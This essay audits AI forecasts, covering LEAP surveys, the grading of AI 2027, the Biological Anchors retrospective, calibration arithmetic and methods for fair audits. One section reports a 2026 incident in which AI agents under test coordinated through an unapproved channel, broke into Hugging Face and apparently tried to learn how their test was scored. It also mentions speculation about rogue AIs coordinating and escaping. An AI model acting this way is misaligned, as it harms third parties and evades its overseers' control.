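LEAP's 10% is also hard to interpret, because some respondents based their low forecasts on the prize's rules rather than on what they thought AI could do. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several respondents said this made a Yes by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible however good the technology became.

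Others did doubt the technology. Some said that Millennium problems need deep new concepts, whereas olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, and several thought that AI would need an entirely new architecture. They could also cite the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. Todd had expected, sensibly at the time, a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having original ideas.

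Less famous results can be hard to score too. Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In the summer, amid news of AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, Planned Obsolescence was ready to count the prediction as wrong, but decided after a closer look that the result was more ambiguous.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

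*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month until AI systems far surpass humans during 2027. It contains many dated numbers that can be compared with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The paper puts the overall pace in 2025 at about 0.65. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months.

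Individual results varied a lot around the average. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It had a leading company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June, and OpenAI reached it in October. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was around $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted. Revenue was further ahead by September 2026, when the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

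The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before combining them, which gave 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse measure. Their original graph of METR's 80% time horizon contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, and 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the model they had meant to plot. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested an overall pace of about 75%.

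The scenario's creators graded their own predictions, which is a reason for some caution, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Progress at 65 or 75% of the predicted pace is still a much smaller error than many of the slow forecasts made. It is unclear how far the scenario counts as a failed forecast. Todd says that it showed the path its creators thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. The scenario gives a single path with no range, so nobody can calculate interval coverage for it.

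Company leaders' predictions with deadlines are even harder to score, because they rarely come with a probability or a rule for deciding whether they came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three as missed: Dario Amodei of Anthropic's prediction about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's about AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. The source is weak because the site selects the "loudest" predictions, only five of its 11 entries have been settled, and AI models check its verdicts.

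Graders who agree on the facts can still score such claims differently. The site counts Altman's claim about agents in the workforce as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own statement that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 to be fairly accurate. Musk's claim, which is much clearer, was wrong.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Observer reports that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. By Todd's rule, the six-month end of that forecast could mean any time from July 2026 to July 2027. The leaders' largest claim is that AI will match or surpass humans some time between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still ahead.

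### What three out of five is worth

Todd counts three outcomes inside his ranges and two outside:

| Question | Todd's central forecast | Outcome so far | In his range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | No |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Over 3 hours by May | On track |
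| Work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Yes, for 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion by July, for OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, on his count |

His intervals therefore covered three of the five outcomes, or 60%. Two of those three successes are provisional because their questions run until the end of December.

Suppose that all five were 80% ranges and that the questions were independent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster then has a 20% chance of missing each one:

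- No misses: 0.8⁵ = 33%
- Exactly one miss: 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 41%
- Two or more misses: 100% − 33% − 41% = 26%

A calibrated forecaster would score three out of five, as Todd did, or worse about a quarter of the time. The chance of scoring exactly three is 20% for a calibrated forecaster and 35% for an overconfident one whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of outcomes. Todd's score is therefore less than twice as likely to come from the overconfident forecaster as from the calibrated one.

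Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panellists for their 25th and 75th percentiles, which should contain only half of all outcomes between them. If Todd's ranges were of the same kind, capturing three outcomes out of five is slightly better than expected, and a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the five 81% of the time.

The direction and size of his misses are more informative than the count. Both outcomes were above his range. With 80% ranges that leave 10% on each side, two or more of five independent outcomes would fall above their ranges only 8% of the time. One outcome was 94%, about three times his central forecast of 32%, but a count of misses treats it the same as an outcome just outside the range.

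But AI questions are not independent, so Todd's two misses may reflect a single mistake about how fast models would get better at reasoning. A longer list of questions can have the same problem. With 20 independent questions and 80% ranges, ten or more misses would happen by luck about 0.3% of the time. If the questions came in four groups of five, and the questions in each group always hit or missed together, the chance would be 18%. Twenty AI benchmarks in one year may provide little more evidence than four unrelated questions.

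Results from several years are better evidence than a single result. Forecasters were much too low on MATH in 2022, about right on several benchmarks in 2025, and much too low on FrontierMath in 2026. These results suggest that many forecasters' ranges were too narrow on the high side. They don't support raising every forecast by a fixed amount, because the Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was already too high.

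### Which failures were interval misses

The clearest interval misses are Hypermind's forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022 and Todd's for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where the outcomes were far above the stated distribution or range. The early Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath was too high. The outcome fell below the crowd's middle half, which should happen a quarter of the time if the crowd is calibrated.

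The LEAP experts' median forecast for FrontierMath was 75% by 2030. Half of all outcomes should be above a good forecaster's median, so exceeding 75% doesn't by itself mean the result fell outside the experts' forecast ranges. But passing 75% about four years early strongly suggests that many experts' ranges for 2026 were also too low.

The olympiad and Millennium Prize questions asked for the probability of an event, so the forecasts had no range that the outcome could fall outside. Checking such forecasts means collecting many of them and seeing whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. One olympiad gold medal and one unvalidated proof are too little evidence for this check.

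Forecasters had listed the fast saturation of FrontierMath as a possible outcome, but they disagreed about when it would come. LEAP, Metaculus and the play-money market all had questions about the benchmark. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No, less than nine months before the date at which Todd reports a score of 94%.

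We can't tell from these scores whether AI reached a result by an unlisted route, because most forecasters gave a number without listing routes. The written reasons that LEAP collects could be used to check this partly, for example by comparing the respondents' claim that AI needed a new architecture for Millennium problems with how OpenAI's system worked.

One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from AI persuasion from "medium" to "high". The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the question never got an answer.

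## Developments that had no question or scenario

A reader can check whether earlier forecasts covered a particular development that turned out to matter by searching them for a question, scenario or pathway that could have included it.

### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 93% when a scoring program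 chose each answer from 1,000 attempts.

A model's capability depended partly on how much computation went into its answers. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for programming contests. On problems from an international olympiad, it scored 213 points when allowed 50 submissions per problem and 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000.

Forecasts built on training compute were poorly suited to include test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model projected how much companies would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy and how efficiently algorithms would use it. Her median date for AGI was about 2053. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that test-time compute was "a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring".

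Her date now looks much too late, but that omission probably contributed little to the error. The retrospective attributes it mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the true figure was closer to 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 600 and 140,000. An analyst who put newer numbers into a 2023 update of the model got a date of 2030.

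People also disagree about whether reasoning models were important enough to count. *o1 a technical primer* says they opened a new way to scale compute. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* argues that test-time compute matters much less than pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and that leaving it out doesn't undermine Cotra's approach. Both could be right, since the importance of an omission depends on the forecast. Cotra's model spans about twelve orders of magnitude of computation, so the gain from longer thinking is small by comparison. But the retrospective also reports a bend in METR's time horizons around 2024, which matters a lot to someone extending that series by two years.

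Cotra allowed for "breakthrough" algorithmic progress, and a generous judge could include o1's use of more computation per answer in that category. But she meant ideas that would make it feasible to train a transformative model. Her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make her calculations irrelevant, so he was in effect arguing for a large residual probability. According to the retrospective, o1 wasn't a big enough change to prove him right.

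Shorter-range forecasts could also have included reasoning models. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. For 2023 to 2024, its predictions included that someone would spend over $1 billion on a single training run and that self-improving agents would beat existing records in a complex environment. Neither describes a model that learns to think for longer, and the report later graded both as misses.

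### Checking the credit for *What 2026 looks like*

An earlier forecast, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), did describe something similar. He wrote it as a history of 2022 to 2026, guessing what would happen in one year, assuming it had happened, and then guessing the next. Admirers credit him with predicting chain of thought and the use of more computation when answering. *Introducing AI 2027* even says "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, although its writer was introducing Kokotajlo's next scenario and had a reason to be generous.

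The scenario's text supports most of this credit:

| Feature of reasoning models | What the 2021 scenario contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | In 2024, models write a "stream of consciousness" of notes to themselves | Yes, but it works badly |
| More computation per answer | In 2025, "making them run longer" before they answer has replaced making them bigger | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | In 2025, developers use it to train whole systems of models | Yes |
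| Training tasks | The board game Diplomacy, with many human opponents | No |
| Date | 2025 | A few months late |

The first row needs some qualification. In the scenario's 2024, the notes drift into gibberish even after extra training, whereas the real o1 worked because it was trained to write better notes. Its release that September would still have surprised a reader who trusted the scenario year by year, though much less than someone who had never considered the idea.

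Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his predicted route to AI agents, through games such as Diplomacy, was "totally wrong", and that laboratories used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead. He said he had reasoned from the obvious next step and had been rather lucky with the exact years. When Collier asked whether people were already working on such systems in 2021, Kokotajlo couldn't remember. If they were, the prediction was less impressive, but it still counts towards list coverage.

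*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 entirely correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. That is impressive for such a detailed story, but the evaluation doesn't cover the 2025 passage about running models for longer. It also checked only claims Kokotajlo had made, so it couldn't reveal developments he had left out.

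### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

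Forecasters had often considered AI systems that could hack, but large-scale, unauthorised cooperation between agents is harder to find in earlier forecasts.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario doesn't seem to include AIs organising among themselves. Many of its AI components work together, but in arrangements that developers design. In its 2025, researchers tempt AIs with chances to profit from treachery, and some misbehave, but few people are shocked because the results depend so much on how each test is set up. In its 2026, chatbots start to give similar accounts of their feelings and desires because training rewards them for it, but they don't organise anything.

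*AI 2027* comes closer. Collier describes it as ending with superhuman agents that can take control from humanity, and Kokotajlo told her that it includes very large groups of agents working together. A lenient judge would count that, but a strict one would object that the scenario is about a struggle for control of the world, and the July agents were present-day models that seem to have been trying to find out how a test was marked.

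The closest description in a less prominent source is a comment under the forum essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*. The commenter thought a rogue AI inside an AI company might coordinate fairly effectively with the other AIs there and interfere with the training of the next model. Another commenter expected AIs to monitor one another, with rewards for those that betrayed a conspiracy. The July incident looks more like what the first commenter described, although one incident isn't enough to establish how such agents usually behave.

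Numerical forecasts covered even less. The survey questions described earlier were about benchmark scores, revenue, time horizons, mathematics and public opinion. The cybersecurity question in the 2025 survey was about scores in hacking contests, so it would have measured the skill but not its unauthorised use. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that an AI incident would cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths that year, and grades it as probably false. Any number of smaller break-ins could have happened without meeting that threshold. In early 2025, another forecaster gave a 70% chance that self-replicating AI would spread across the cloud before 2030. That forecast is about AIs escaping, which they could do without cooperating with each other.

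A full search of Metaculus or LEAP might find a closer question. On this evidence, some lists included AIs cooperating against their developers' wishes, but mostly as something much more powerful systems would do.

### Chatbots before the alarm

The forum essay describes a different omission, from early discussions of AI risk. These often asked whether a superhuman system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. Instead, companies connected much weaker general-purpose systems to the internet themselves and sold access to them. Wider alarm came after ChatGPT let people with no previous interest in AI see how fast it was improving. The essay's writer had foreseen neither the commercial release nor the change in public opinion.

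A forecast of when AGI will arrive could be perfectly accurate and still miss both, because they concern what companies and the public do with a capability. Detailed stories about AI risk could have included them. The writer didn't know of any that had highlighted the possibility, but a reader replied that something like it had always been among his default scenarios. He cited a 2015 paper by Sotala and Yampolskiy and a 2018 chapter by Sotala, which discussed how the profit motive would lead companies to deploy ever more capable systems. He conceded that neither had described today's practice of releasing general models to everyone. A second reader had bought the book containing Sotala's chapter and read a good part of it, but had not reached that chapter, which was chapter 22.

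*What 2026 looks like* includes about half of this development. In its scenario, companies sell chatbots in 2022, roughly when that happened, and by 2023 the hype is "insane". But fear of losing control of AI grows mainly among people who already studied that risk, while the broader public worries about propaganda and censorship.

The essay argues that forecasters often predict one thing correctly but forget that people will react to it. Its writer made this mistake with Covid, expecting countries with and without lockdowns to differ more than they did. People who read about crowded hospitals stayed at home even when nobody ordered them to. The essay calls a forecast "incongruent" if hospitals overflow while restaurants stay full, or if everybody can talk to a capable AI and nobody new becomes worried. This check is useful because forecasters can apply it before they know the outcome.

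It is less clear how much blame forecasters deserve. According to the essay's title, the next omission will also look avoidable afterwards, though the writer admits that this impression may be hindsight bias. The writer thinks it would have been unfair to expect anyone to describe today's language models before GPT-2 came out in 2019, but that a "ChatGPT moment" became foreseeable as a possibility sometime between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That is a much better claim than "we should have known", because someone could check whether any forecaster published a mention of it in that period.

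### Why precursors are easy to find

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once we know an event happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Someone who knows about o1 and searches for precursors will recognise "notes to self" at once, although a reader in 2021 saw it as one guess among dozens.

There are also many old documents to search. Suppose 500 essays, papers and comment threads about the future of AI each have a 1% chance of containing a passage that loosely resembles some later development. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Finding a precursor among that many documents is therefore almost no evidence that forecasters as a group saw the development coming.

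This problem gets worse as the earlier text gets vaguer. *o1 a technical primer* connects reasoning models to the "Bitter Lesson", the principle that general methods which use more computation eventually perform best, and notes that the principle covers searching for answers as well as learning from data. That's true, and it may help explain why o1 works. But the principle gives no date and would fit many other systems equally well, so it shouldn't count as a forecast of reasoning models.

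Even the same person can judge differently, at different times, whether the same events match a prediction. In Kokotajlo's scenario, American conservatives build their own separate internet services by 2026. Replying to the 2025 evaluation, he joked that this hadn't happened, but that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were "basically on track". A year later he told Collier that he thought the prediction had failed.

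The choice of cases creates a second bias, this time towards finding omissions. Reasoning models, the July break-in and the release of chatbots are worth discussing because they surprised people. If forecasters had listed 90 of a decade's 100 important AI developments, an essay about surprises would still draw its examples from the other ten. These cases show how an omission can happen, but nobody can use them to calculate how often omissions happen.

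The reputation of *What 2026 looks like* also benefits from selection. People still discuss it in 2026 because so much of it came true, and they have less reason to reread 2021 scenarios that went wrong. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce something they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That fairly tests his skill against theirs, but the average scenario from that year could still have been poor.

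### Written down somewhere, or in the forecasts people used

People who argue over whether a development was foreseen often mean different things by "unforeseen". Some mean that nobody had described it, and others mean that it was missing from the forecasts people relied on.

| Development | Did anyone describe it beforehand? | Was it in prominent forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Yes, in most respects, in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario | Not in Biological Anchors |
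| Unauthorised cooperation between agents | Partly, in a forum comment about a rogue AI | Arguably in *AI 2027*, among superhuman agents |
| Commercial release before wider alarm | The release, in work from 2015 and 2018 | The release, in Kokotajlo's scenario; the alarm, only weakly |

The answers in the last column depend on which forecasts count as prominent and on who was using them. Someone planning around Cotra's dates in 2022 had no reason to expect reasoning models, even though Kokotajlo had described something like them a year earlier. That person needed to read more widely, or needed a forecaster who collected other people's ideas, rather than more imagination. If nobody has described a development, someone has to think of it, which is one reason for writing scenarios.

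### How to run a fair audit

An auditor should first choose the forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how well they did, such as taking every forecast that government reports cited in a given year. The auditor also needs copies from that time, because writers may edit their forecasts after publishing them. Kokotajlo clearly marked the notes he later added to his scenario, but other writers may be less careful.

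Next, a panel that hasn't seen the forecasts lists the developments that mattered. This is hard to arrange for AI, because most specialists have read the well-known forecasts. The panel could instead consist of people who deal with the effects of AI in their jobs, such as accountants, doctors and network administrators, with a few specialists to explain technical changes. They should work from news and company records covering the whole period, and include important developments that everyone expected, so that the list doesn't again consist only of surprises.

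Separate readers then extract the predictions from each forecast, which takes some judgment. For the 2025 evaluation of Kokotajlo's scenario, the evaluator looked for predictions by hand and also had OpenAI's o3-mini model do it. The model listed 29, and the evaluator accepted 23. It found two predictions that the evaluator had missed but overlooked several others, including the passage about a stream of consciousness. Two people working independently would probably catch most of these omissions.

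The auditor must also set the matching rules before anyone compares the two lists. For reasoning models, a loose rule might require only that the forecast mention models using more computation to answer. A stricter rule might also require it to mention reinforcement learning, and the strictest might add the right kind of training problem and a date accurate to within a year. Kokotajlo's scenario passes the first two rules and fails the third. Reporting all three results would be more informative than arguing over one. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would change each of its verdicts. An auditor could do the same for borderline matches.

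Predictions deserve more credit when they were harder to make. The 2025 evaluation rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to base it on. The evaluator spent about an hour grading, mostly by intuition, so hindsight could easily have affected the ratings. Judges would do better to rate difficulty using documents from when the prediction was made, before they learn whether it came true.

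The auditor can measure how lenient the matching is by mixing in decoys, which are plausible developments that never happened. Suppose a panel supplies 20 real developments and another group writes 20 decoys, both without seeing the forecasts. A short forecast matches eight real developments and one decoy, while a very long forecast matches 15 real developments and 12 decoys. The long forecast has much better list coverage, at 75% against 40%, but it also matches 60% of the decoys. A reader who prepared for everything in it would have put a lot of effort into developments that never happened.

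Existing scorecards can't replace such an audit. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is unusually open, but the 48% hit rate is a share of the report's own predictions, so the share of actual developments that its forecasts covered could be far higher or far lower.

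## How forecasting models and scenario sets allow for omissions

Most published forecasting models make some allowance for possibilities their makers didn't think of. This allowance may be a probability inside the model or an adjustment the forecaster makes to the model's output afterwards. Its direction matters as well as its size, because an unlisted pathway could bring a capability sooner or later than the listed ones.

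### The anchors in Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 forecasts *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). It goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount, using the methods of 2020.
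3. Lower that estimate for each later year, because algorithms improve.
4. Find out when somebody will be able to afford it.

Nobody knew the answer to the second step, so Cotra weighted six possible answers, which she called "anchors". She measured them in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
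| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback quickly | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
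| Evolution | What all animals' brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | – | – | 10% |

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that the lifetime anchor has little influence on the result because its weight is low.

Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covers only the possibility that all six anchors are much too low, so it can only make the forecast later. A commenter under Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* describes the 10% as the chance that no amount of computation would have been enough with the ideas of 2020. Cotra assigns no separate probability to an unlisted pathway that needs less computation than the anchors.

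The residual also has little effect on Cotra's forecast. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 80% by 2100. Sharing the residual 10% among her six anchors would have raised those figures to 20% and 89%. Her conservative and aggressive settings gave 2% and 45% for 2036, so her choice of inputs mattered far more than the residual. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which list no pathways, gave 8% for 2036.

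Cotra dealt with cheaper pathways by argument. She wrote that each anchor stood for "a relatively broad space of 'unknown unknown' paths" of similar difficulty, as well as the one path she had described. She also argued that by the time anyone can afford to train an enormous model, someone may already have found a cheaper way. If so, her probabilities should be too low.

Suppose the forecasting model gives a 50% chance that the enormous AI model will be affordable by 2050, and there is an independent 30% chance of a cheaper route by then. The chance that at least one is available is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%.

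Cotra didn't make this correction, because she thought other omissions roughly offset it. Her model covers only whether the computation is affordable, so it leaves out possible delays from a shortage of data, slow safety testing or regulation. She expected the model to be too optimistic about 2025 for this reason, and too pessimistic about 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then. She treated the output as a rough central estimate, and admitted that she was combining many considerations that a more careful analysis would separate.

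### Would a new paradigm make the anchors irrelevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the report in a fictional dialogue, arguing that its numbers describe one way of building AI and that the first AGI will probably come from another. The parameter and training example counts for a large neural network may be irrelevant to a system that works differently. He compared the method to noticing that the brain uses 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

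Yudkowsky also tested the method on the past. He estimated that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implied that AI techniques had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, someone using 2006 techniques could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with 50 times as much computation. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers.

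Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, estimated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computation by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more by this measure. For reaching the 2015 standard, however, software looked far more important, because the old programs hardly improve with that much extra computation. This is some evidence that a method like Cotra's is safer over a range in which existing algorithms still benefit from more computation, but nobody knows in advance where that range ends.

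A new paradigm could also delay AI. Perhaps deep learning can't produce AGI and the necessary idea is decades away, or perhaps the next approach needs more computation than the present one. Alexander thought this was a strong reply to Yudkowsky, because Hans Moravec had made a similar forecast from brain computation in 1988 and expected AGI too early. Yudkowsky accepted that the forecast could be wrong in either direction but thought new paradigms would probably speed up progress.

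Karnofsky, who led Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption she didn't make. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he quotes her passages on other paths and interprets the model as a "soft upper bound". If a very large neural network would be enough for AGI, the year in which somebody can afford one is a rough latest date, and a better idea only makes AGI come sooner. He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would arrive by 2040, since deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

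This reply shows that Cotra hadn't ignored the possibility. But the bound only holds if the enormous network would work, which Yudkowsky denied. He expected a scaled-up GPT, with the training methods of the time, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-3, but developers have also changed how they train and run models, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

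Reading the model as a bound also makes it less informative. An upper bound of 2050 is consistent with AGI arriving in 2032 or in 2045. Karnofsky partly accepted this limitation when he wrote that the report gives people who already expect AGI soon, for unrelated reasons, no positive argument to change their minds. Since Cotra herself used the result as a central estimate, it seems fair to judge it as one.

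### A wrong parameter or a missing pathway?

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), asking why such good premises had led to a date around 2050. Cotra had been right that more computation would keep producing better AI, and nearly right about how much companies would spend on it. Alexander judges the date about twenty years too late, but only compared with newer forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The true size of the error is unknown because AGI hasn't arrived.

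He mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year instead of 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained several image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which is about 68% progress a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

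Later research found that the rate can differ by a factor of ten between tasks and is slower on easy ones. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so the paper understated progress at the frontier. Without Cotra's downward adjustment, the estimate would still have been only 68%, about a third of the later figure.

In the Epoch AI figures that Alexander uses, the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year. Algorithmic progress of 200% a year makes each unit of computation three times as useful, so effective computation grows about 10.7-fold. With Cotra's 30%, it would grow only about 4.7-fold. Effective computation has to grow by a factor of 10¹¹ to get from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium neural-network anchor at 10³⁴. This takes about 16 years at 4.7-fold a year and a little under 11 at 10.7-fold. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress therefore moves the anchor's date from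 2036 to 2031. Cotra's actual model didn't hold growth constant, so this gives only a rough idea of how much the rates matter.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander later passed on a complaint from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about another parameter. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so someone could have made nearly the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. Alexander found the point interesting enough to ask whether everyone had missed it.

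Other critics think the post-mortem is too kind to the method. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* argues that test-time compute was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. So something other than larger training runs must have produced much of the improvement. A commenter who disagreed with the post thought test-time compute mattered much less than pre-training. The commenter granted that it had added roughly two years of progress almost free, but thought it soon becomes too expensive to extend much further.

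The same post objects to averaging anchors at all. Averaging several estimates reduces random error if each is a noisy measurement of the right thing, but it doesn't help if all of them measure the wrong thing. The evolution anchor, for instance, consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the central one alone gives almost the same date. The worm computation therefore has little effect on the forecast, but this also means that six anchors gave little more protection against an omission than one.

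A wrong parameter explains most of the error in Cotra's forecast, because replacing the old growth rates with newer ones in a later version of the same model was enough to move the date to about 2030. A missing pathway, reasoning models, probably explains some of the progress since 2024. But the two explanations overlap, because "algorithmic progress" is a single number for the effect of all the ideas researchers will have, including those nobody has had yet. When Cotra chose 30% for that number, she was in effect estimating how much unlisted ideas would contribute, and her estimate was too low.

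A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input until the date looked respectable again. Her later update, which brought the date forward, contained about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate. Alexander appears to have replied that she had only one study to go on and so had little freedom to adjust. That is slightly overstated, since she also knew of Katja Grace's 2013 work, but he is right that a motive is hard to prove or disprove.

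### *AI 2027* and its allowance for unknown gaps

*AI 2027* came with a forecast of when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, able to do the programming work of AI research much faster and more cheaply than people. Eli Lifland and his colleagues used two methods and preferred the one called "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI systems would reach the top of RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks that also appeared in the 2025 survey. A system could do that and still fail at a real programmer's job, so they listed the remaining gaps, such as working with large bodies of code or without quick feedback. They estimated how long each gap would take to close, then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

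One of the listed gaps stood for difficulties that the forecasters hadn't identified. This is better than leaving them out, and readers can change the allowance because it is part of the model. But closing a gap can't take less than zero time, so this entry, like Cotra's 10%, can move the forecast date later but can't represent an unlisted shortcut.

The other method extended METR's time horizons. A blogger who works as a computational physicist went through the code in 2025 and published a long critique. One version of the method started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The time needed for n doublings is then:

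4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

However large n becomes, the answer never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon is infinite less than four years after the start. The starting horizon and the horizon needed for a superhuman coder hardly affect the date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
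|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (about 250 working hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (about 20,000 working hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about how capable the system had to be, but their dates on the curve were only eight months apart. When another reader set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

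The project ran the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates. But it kept the 10% fixed in every run, so the range didn't reflect any uncertainty about the number that mattered most. The range also left out the endless other curves that rise faster than an exponential. A wide range from a simulation can therefore wrongly suggest that the modeller has allowed for everything.

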